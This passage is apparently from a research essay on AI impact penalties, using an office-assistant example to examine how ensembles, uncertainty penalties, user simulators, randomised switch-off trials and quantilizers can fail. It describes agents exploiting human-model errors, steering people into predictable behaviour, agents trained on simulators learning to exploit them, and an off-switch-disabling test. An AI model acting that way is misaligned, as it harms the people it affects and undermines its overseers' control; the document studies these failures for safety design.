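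Partly shared errors reduce how much an ensemble is worth. If the errors of $K$ equally accurate models have an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four language-model judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

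In the earlier example with 100 equally harmful plans, the true impact was 1.0 and the lowest estimate from one model averaged 0.50. Averaging four models with independent errors would raise that lowest estimate to 0.75, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.56, it rises only to 0.59. With that correlation, no number of models would raise it above 0.63.

Five judges still did somewhat better than one in Afrin and Shihab's own test, where the judges picked the best of 32 answers to school maths problems. The panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and its scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. No other rule for combining scores did reliably better than the mean. Differences between the rules were hard to detect in this test, because the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

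If a company used several language models to simulate Ana, the models would probably share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one large set of results and 60% on another, roughly double the baseline rates or more. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so replacing an ensemble's models with more accurate ones may also make the ensemble less varied.

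*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Part of the correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this also raises the correlation among human forecasters.

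*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that a majority vote of 15 models answers 84.3% of questions correctly, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. Yet on 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 is right, which is encouraging for impact penalties. A vote can't use this, because nobody knows which model to believe. A penalty based on the highest estimate can, because if only one model predicts that Ana will stop reading reports, its estimate sets the penalty. But at least one model in 15 may not be right so often about how people react to something new, particularly after an agent has searched for plans that all 15 get wrong.

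A designer could also penalise unfamiliarity directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) analyses a penalty of roughly the form $\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}$, where $h$ is the reward model's internal description of an answer and $\Sigma$ records how such descriptions vary among answers written before reinforcement learning. The penalty is large for answers that differ from these earlier ones in unusual ways, even if an ensemble would agree about them. In Ana's case, a similar penalty could flag the summaries as unfamiliar even when all five human models confidently predict 18 or 19 reviews.

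This only works if the description of Ana's office includes the summaries. If the models' input lists her workload and the time of day but not which features are on, the office looks the same with and without summaries, so neither disagreement among the models nor distance from the records will reveal the change.

### What caution costs

A pessimistic rule also blocks harmless plans. Suppose the assistant could sort Ana's inbox for a reward of 6, with a true impact of 1. Four models estimate the impact correctly and the fifth puts it at 9. The mean penalty is 2.6, so the plan scores 3.4. Adding one standard deviation to the penalty lowers the score to 0.2. If the penalty is the highest of the five estimates, the plan scores −3 and the assistant does nothing.

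Adding models makes the maximum a more cautious estimate, even if none of the models is unusually bad. With independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the truth, and the highest of 50 is 2.2 above it. A designer who adds models to catch rare errors must therefore accept more false alarms, lower $\lambda$ or use a less extreme rule.

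Yu and colleagues' one exception shows that an uncertainty penalty can greatly reduce performance. On recordings of a one-legged hopping robot that included expert performances, MOPO scored 23.7, while the agent without the penalty scored 56.0 and simple imitation of the recordings scored 111.9. MOReL, which is also pessimistic, later scored 108.7 on the same type of data, so pessimism alone doesn't explain MOPO's low score. Performance seems to depend heavily on how a method measures uncertainty and how it responds to it.

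*Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied MOPO's penalty to a learned model of a video service's users. It tested the recommenders on simulated users built from real viewing logs. With the penalty, 47.9% of recommendations on one dataset came from the categories that dominated the training data, compared with 36.2% without it. The share rose with the penalty's weight. On a second dataset the difference was much smaller, 34.3% against 30.6%.

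On the first dataset, the penalised recommender chose videos that suited users better, but sessions averaged 12.8 videos instead of 15.6. The sessions were shorter partly because the researchers had programmed the simulated users to leave when a category came up again too soon. They based the rule on logs from real video and music services, where equally active users were less likely to return the next day if their viewing or listening had been more repetitive.

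An agent with an uncertainty-based impact penalty would probably also favour people and activities that the records cover well. Ana's assistant might help staff with ordinary jobs and leave alone anyone whose work is unusual. The assistant would be safe for the second group but of little use to them.

### Does the agent gain by keeping people predictable?

An agent can lower an uncertainty penalty by avoiding unfamiliar people, but also by changing people so that the models can predict them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes this second incentive in a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by improving its predictions or by changing its users until their clicks are easier to predict. The paper proposes a simple test in which a prediction above 0.5 makes the next target less variable. A learner fails if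 it uses such predictions to make later targets easier to predict.

Suppose Ana's assistant can earn a reward of 12 by giving her a new search tool. All five models predict that she would review 20 reports a week without it, but with it they predict 24, 21, 20, 17 and 18. In reality she would still review 20. The assistant could also combine the tool with a rigid timetable that makes her review 18 reports a week, which all five models predict correctly.

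| Rule for combining | Score of search tool | Score of tool with timetable |
|---|---|---|
| True impact | 12 | 10 |
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 8.6 | 10 |
| Maximum | 8 | 10 |

The two plans tie when ranked by the mean. Both cautious rules rank the timetable first, although it leaves Ana less free and changes her work more. The assistant gains from controlling her because control removes the differences between the models' predictions.

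One possible remedy is to penalise only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, and ignore randomness in the behaviour itself. Suppose Ana normally does 10 to 30 reviews a week, depending on the number of accidents, and all the models predict this correctly. Yu and colleagues' practical penalty uses the largest spread that any model predicts, so it would also penalise this variation, and the assistant would gain by making her do the same number of reviews every week. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead describes MOPO-style penalties as based on disagreement between models. A penalty based on disagreement would be close to zero here, because the models agree on both the average and the spread.

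An epistemic penalty gives the agent no reason to suppress variation that the models already account for. It doesn't help with the search tool, where the models' predictions differ because there is too little data, so the assistant would still gain by steering Ana towards behaviour that is common in the records.

The result also depends on whether the penalty applies to uncertainty about Ana's behaviour or to uncertainty about the assistant's effect on it. Suppose she decides on her own to try a way of working that nobody has recorded. The five models disagree widely about how many reports she will review. But if the assistant leaves her alone, each model predicts the same number in both branches, so every distance is zero and the models agree about impact. The assistant therefore can't lower a penalty on uncertainty about its effect by talking her out of the new way of working. If it tried,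 the distances would depend on what she would otherwise have done, which the models disagree about.

A bound that adds up the possible errors in both branches doesn't have this advantage. It penalises uncertainty about Ana even if the assistant's plan has nothing to do with her, which gives the assistant a reason to make her more predictable. Since this bound is the simplest way to get the guarantee described above, there is some tension between guaranteeing a limit on impact and leaving people free to do new things.

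These conclusions are inferred from how the penalties are built. No study found so far tests whether an agent with an epistemic penalty tries less hard to make people predictable. Gao and colleagues' experiment can't answer this question because their penalty mixed both kinds of uncertainty and their user model treated each person's interests as fixed. Their recommender could choose familiar videos, but it couldn't change users' interests to make them more predictable.

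Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is also difficult in practice. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weights uncertainty in the model separately from disagreement among simulated human raters, but this requires several ratings of the same thing. Records of office life rarely contain the same situation twice. If two people in similar situations did different things, the cause may be chance or something the records leave out. A designer who wrongly attributes the difference to chance will exempt it from the penalty, and the agent can then exploit the model's errors in those situations.

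## Can better data, monitoring or a different penalty remove the problem?

Ensembles and uncertainty penalties are meant to limit the damage from the human model's errors without correcting them. A designer could also correct the errors with new data, look for them by comparing predictions with people's behaviour, or choose a penalty that depends less on predicting people.

### Retraining on what the agent causes

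DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method by Ross and colleagues, retrains an imitating program on an expert's answers about the situations the program reaches. The company could retrain its human model in a similar loop. It would train the assistant against the current model, deploy the assistant, record what people do, add these records to the old ones, and retrain both the model and the assistant.

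Retraining can correct a model that missed how people react, even if every member of an ensemble missed it too. In Ana's office, the assistant switches on the summaries in the first round, and the new records show that people with summaries review about 5 reports a week. If the model's input includes whether the summaries are on, the retrained model predicts 5, plan B scores −1, and the assistant goes back to handling messages.

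However, each mistake has to affect someone before it can be corrected. DAgger's expert can say what they would do without doing it, but Ana may not know in advance that she would stop opening reports. Suppose 10 of the assistant's 1,000 possible plans are harmful but the model rates them as harmless, each for a different reason. Optimisation may find them one after another, so removing them all could take ten harmful deployments. If the model misjudges all ten for the same reason, such as their use of summaries, one deployment may be enough. The company could try each new version in a single office, which would limit the harm but also produce fewer records.

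Retraining helps much less with the baseline. Every new record comes from an office that has the assistant, so predictions for an office without it still depend on records from before it arrived. If the company reorganises afterwards, no record shows how the reorganised office works without the assistant.

### Simulators trained on conversations

Existing conversations with chatbots are a cheaper source of data. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a bound on how much a simulated user's errors can matter. Let $\delta_t$ be the average difference between the simulated and the real user's reply probabilities at turn $t$, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward for one turn. Over $H$ turns, the agent's total reward with the simulator differs from its total with real users by at most

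$$R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\,\delta_t$$

Early errors add more to the bound because they affect every later turn. With 7 turns and $\delta_t = 0.1$ at every turn, the bound is $2.8R_{\max}$, while the total reward for the conversation is at most $7R_{\max}$. Accuracy on old logs doesn't guarantee a small bound, because $\delta_t$ is averaged over the conversations real people would have with that particular agent.

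Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to edit documents and to tutor students in mathematics. The table gives its test scores, measured by overlap with a reference document for editing and by the percentage of correct final answers for mathematics.

| Training | Editing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3 |
| On fixed past conversations | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| With a prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3 |
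| With a fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5 |

Training an agent with a language model that was only prompted to play the user made the agent worse at editing. Wang and colleagues report that such simulators tend to accept wrong answers and reveal the correct one, and that agents learn to exploit this. When the simulator was fine-tuned on conversations, training with it no longer made the agent worse.

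No real people took part, though. The paper describes the fine-tuning data as human conversations, but another language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in them. The same model judged the mathematics answers and played the user in the tests, so the fine-tuned simulator had learned to resemble the test user. The result is good evidence that it helps to match the simulator to whoever the agent will meet, but not that this simulator resembles people.

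In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on people's conversations with assistants. Some conversations included the users' notes on why they had sent a message and what they thought of the reply. In further training, the researchers rewarded the simulator for 13 awkward habits found in these conversations, such as shifting the goalposts or ignoring a request for clarification.

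Phan and colleagues then trained one agent with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5. They tested both in eight environments with nine other simulated users. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.54 against 26.10. The gain ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 playing the user to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

This is decent evidence that the agent didn't depend on quirks of its own simulator. But no people tested the agents, unlike in the study by Suh and colleagues, and five of the nine test users were general-purpose models, which can be misleading stand-ins for people. Phan and colleagues themselves found that a GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading models played the users. With simulators built for the purpose, the rate came within 10.3 percentage points of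 the human figure.

For an impact penalty, the simulator would also have to predict how the agent changes people's behaviour, and neither paper tests that. Li and Ji's climate study showed that a more realistic simulator can be worse at predicting such changes.

### Testing with a different human model

A designer could split the records and train a human model on each part, then use one model in the penalty and the other to check the finished agent. In the earlier example with 100 equally harmful plans, the true impact was 1.0 and the chosen plan's estimate averaged 0.50. A second model with independent errors would estimate that plan's impact at 1.0 on average, because the agent did not select for the second model's mistakes. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second estimate averages 0.72. The check therefore catches only those errors in the first model that the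 second does not share.

A second model also becomes less reliable as a check the more the designer uses it to choose between assistants. Suppose the designer trains 20 assistants, all with a true impact of 1.0, and deploys the one with the lowest estimated impact under the second model. If that model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the chosen assistant's estimated impact averages about 0.63. The second model is now part of the optimisation, so the designer needs a third to check the result.

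A tougher check is to search for people the agent handles badly. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) did this in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*. They optimised a simulated customer to make an agent fail, while the customer still pursued a legitimate goal and supplied the necessary information. On retail tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash's chance of succeeding on all four attempts fell from 32% to 10%. A similar search could look for the plausible reaction that gives a plan the largest impact. But language models judged which customers were plausible, and a long search might find customers that the judges wrongly accept. The optimizer's curse would then make the agent look worse than it is, which is safer than making it look better.

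An agent's success rate is a poor guide to whether its human model works. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had seven language models take turns as the customer in 375 customer-service tasks, always with the same GPT-5.5 agent. They checked whether each customer followed its private instructions, such as waiting to be asked before giving information. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated customer had broken at least one instruction.

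Abandoning the goal was a fairly rare violation, but it lowered the agent's success rate by 51.5 percentage points on average. The most common violation, in which the customer volunteered information too early, lowered it by only 4.3 points. Successful agents made about one fewer tool call (a request to another program) in these conversations, so they got the same reward for less work. Training on them would give an agent little practice at asking questions, and this would be hard to detect from the reward.

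Jain and Sandhu measured obedience to instructions, not resemblance to people, and they didn't train any agents. Their language-model judge also missed some failures. Of the 54 phone-support conversations in which the customer failed to carry out a required action on the phone, 23 still passed every applicable criterion. To find out whether a human model is right, a designer eventually has to observe real people.

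### Comparing predictions with behaviour

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small drone flying around somebody who is walking. The drone's model assumes that people take efficient routes to their goals:

$$P(u \mid x) \propto e^{\beta Q(x,u)}$$

where $x$ is the person's position, $u$ is a possible step and $Q$ is how well that step serves the assumed goal. Researchers usually treat $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as confidence in the model. After each real step, the drone uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for about ten values of $\beta$. If the person swerves around a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about, low values become more probable, the predicted positions spread out and the drone keeps its distance.

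The researchers replayed recordings of 48 walks by 16 people to a simulated drone. With the unknown spill, the drone that adjusted its confidence almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than drones with a fixed high or low confidence. The method assumes that people don't react to the robot, and the people in these recordings couldn't react to it.

This approach wouldn't work unchanged in an impact penalty. Wider predictions make the drone more careful because they include more places where it might hit somebody, but equally wide predictions in both branches of an impact estimate cancel out. When confidence is low, the system would have to raise the penalty directly or refer the decision to a person.

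The comparison also tests only the action branch, because only that future happens. If the model predicts that Ana will do 19 reviews with summaries and she does 5, the error is obvious within a week. But if only the baseline is wrong, every prediction people can check is correct, so confidence in the model rises while the estimated impact stays too low.

### Switching the agent off at random

To test the baseline, somebody has to leave the agent idle. Armstrong and Levinstein define their baseline as the world in which a chance event keeps the AI off. The signal that turns on the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny probability of blocking it. They want the AI to be on almost always, so it has to predict what the world would be like if it stayed off. A designer who blocks the signal often can observe that world instead.

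Suppose a company gives the assistant to 100 randomly chosen safety officers and leaves it idle for another 100. The estimated effect is the difference between the groups' average reviews, with a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{on}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{off}}}}$$

where $n_{\text{on}}$ and $n_{\text{off}}$ are the group sizes. If officers' reviews vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5, the standard error is about 0.7. The effect of plan B, 15 fewer reviews, would be unmistakable, and plan A's effect of 2 would usually show up as well. Leaving the assistant idle for only 50 officers out of 1,000 gives about the same precision. Agarwal and Sen's browser extension, which hid AI summaries from a random group of searchers, was an experiment of this type.

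The company gets a different baseline depending on whether it randomises people or periods. Officers who have never had the assistant show the baseline of inaction since the start. Pausing the assistant for random weeks shows how people behave after they have come to rely on it, which is closer to the stepwise baseline. If Ana has forgotten how to spot a fault, she will miss it in the paused weeks too, so that comparison won't count her lost skill.

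People may also react to the experiment itself. Armstrong and Levinstein propose sealing the AI in a box, partly so that nobody can tell whether it is on. An office assistant can't work that way. Staff will notice when it is missing, and some will borrow summaries from colleagues who have them. Randomising whole offices reduces this borrowing, but it takes more offices to get the same precision.

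Besides withholding help from one group, a trial exposes the other to any harm the assistant does. Idling is also dangerous when the agent is driving a car. Finally, a trial gives only one average for the agent's whole behaviour, which is enough to check a finished assistant but far too little to train one that tries thousands of variations.

Averages can also hide large effects on individual officers. A template that halves one officer's reviews and raises another's by the same number has no average effect. A disaster that strikes one officer in 10,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 100. If it doesn't appear, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

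If the company trained the assistant on the measured difference, the assistant could exploit a new loophole by sending its summaries to the idle offices as well. Once everyone reviewed 5 reports a week, the measured impact would be zero.

### Measuring the agent's options instead

Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in the agent's options and has no explicit term for people. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) found in *Conservative Agency* that those options can be measured with random extra goals, and that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in their small gridworlds. The agent can learn by trial and error how well it could achieve each goal, without a separate model of people or anything else.

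But what the agent can achieve depends on what people do next, so the values it learns implicitly depend on their reactions. Those values can be as wrong about unfamiliar situations as a human model's predictions. Comparing them after only one step also misses delayed effects. In one test, the agent would be shut down unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps. If the extra goal is to stay on and the discount factor is 0.996, comparing one step of action with one step of inaction gives a penalty of 1, although the full effect is worth 250. The agent without a model failed this test. The agents that passed used rollouts with a perfect model of the environment.

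The measure could also miss Ana's case. If she stops reading reports, the assistant can still do nearly everything it could do before, so the penalty may stay close to zero even with perfect predictions.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which builds on this penalty, raises $\lambda$ after each observed harm and lowers it after safe actions. Real outcomes can thus correct a penalty that is generally too weak, but changing $\lambda$ has no effect where the estimated impact is zero.

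### Watching many coarse variables

Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse variables look further from any model of people. Their simplest measure is

$$\max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

where $V_w$ is one combination of values for all the variables, $X$ means that the AI is on and $\neg X$ that it is off. Nobody has to define the variables perfectly, because the protection comes from their number. An AI that takes over the world would disturb so many that hiding every change should be very hard.

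The AI still has to estimate those probabilities, and share prices depend on what traders do. A single wrong prediction about how people react can leave all the later changes out of the forecast at once, in share prices, electricity use and everything else. If errors were independent across variables, a plan whose effect on one variable was missed would probably still have a predicted effect on another.

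Armstrong and Levinstein count on some effects being hard to predict. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, whose mood then decides a close election. They don't want this to count as high impact, and it won't if the AI couldn't have foreseen it, because the two probabilities will be nearly equal. That is sensible in this case, but under the same rule, a large effect on people also doesn't count if the model is bad at predicting it.

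Coarse variables also miss small harms by design. One officer's unread reports would not show up in national statistics. Finer variables would show them, but the agent would then also be penalised for trivial changes. Lindner and colleagues add that designers of advanced systems may not control how finely an AI represents the world.

### Removing the incentive to change people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, don't penalise impact at all. They pick out a "delicate" part of the world, such as people's preferences, and calculate the agent's reward as if its action had not affected that part. If $Z(a)$ is how the delicate part would develop after action $a$, and $\bar a$ is a default action, the agent maximises

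$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z(\bar a))\big] \quad\text{instead of}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z(a))\big]$$

In their example, an agent wants an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. Pushing the person into the river and taking that path earns 10 points, while the long way round earns 1. With the path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as though the person were still standing there. The short path is then worth nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

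Designers need an estimate of $Z(\bar a)$. They can simulate people under a trusted policy, write a rule for how preferences usually develop, or freeze preferences at their current values. Freezing removes the part of the human model that forecasts how people will change, but the designer still has to model how people with those preferences would respond to each action. Experiments alone can't replace the rest of the model, because beyond a single time step even unlimited trials don't determine the path-specific effect without further assumptions.

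A wrong estimate of $Z(\bar a)$ does less harm here than in an impact penalty. As long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the agent does, the agent can't raise its score by changing the delicate part of the world. It may pursue a somewhat wrong objective, but it has no reason to steer people into situations where the model is wrong.

However, the method does not prevent side effects. Ana's assistant earns 14 points under plan B because managers like the summaries, and it would earn the same if she kept reading every report. Her neglect does not help the assistant earn the reward, so removing the incentive to cause it does not prevent it.

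Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only when the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended influence seldom harms it. They tested the method on the simulated recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, whose users become more interested in whatever they see. All three ways of estimating $Z(\bar a)$ slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, without making the recommendations much less accurate. Some drift occurred even when recommendations were random.

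### Optimising less

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits the search instead of improving the estimate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and accidentally causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, ranks them by estimated score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. This raises each plan's probability by a factor of at most $1/q$, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of picking at random from the whole distribution.

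If a model wrongly estimates zero impact for 1 plan in 100, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks one of those plans at most 10% of the time, however many plans it considers. With normally distributed errors and a true impact of 1.0, the estimated impact of the plans it picks stays at about 0.65 on average, while the lowest estimate among 1,000 plans averages 0.35.

This protects well against harm that is rare among ordinary plans. If one plan in a million forges Ana's signature, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most once in 100,000 choices. It protects much less against more common harm. If 5% of ordinary plans switch on the summaries and they all reach the top tenth, the assistant picks one of them half the time. The tenfold factor also compounds if the assistant chooses again every week, so the designer has to apply the method to whole plans.

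The starting distribution usually has to come from people, so the quantilizer has the same problem as the KL constraint. If a learned imitation assigns a 1% chance to something Ana would never do, the quantilizer can raise it to 10%. Drawing from recorded plans avoids the imitation but limits the assistant to things somebody has already done.
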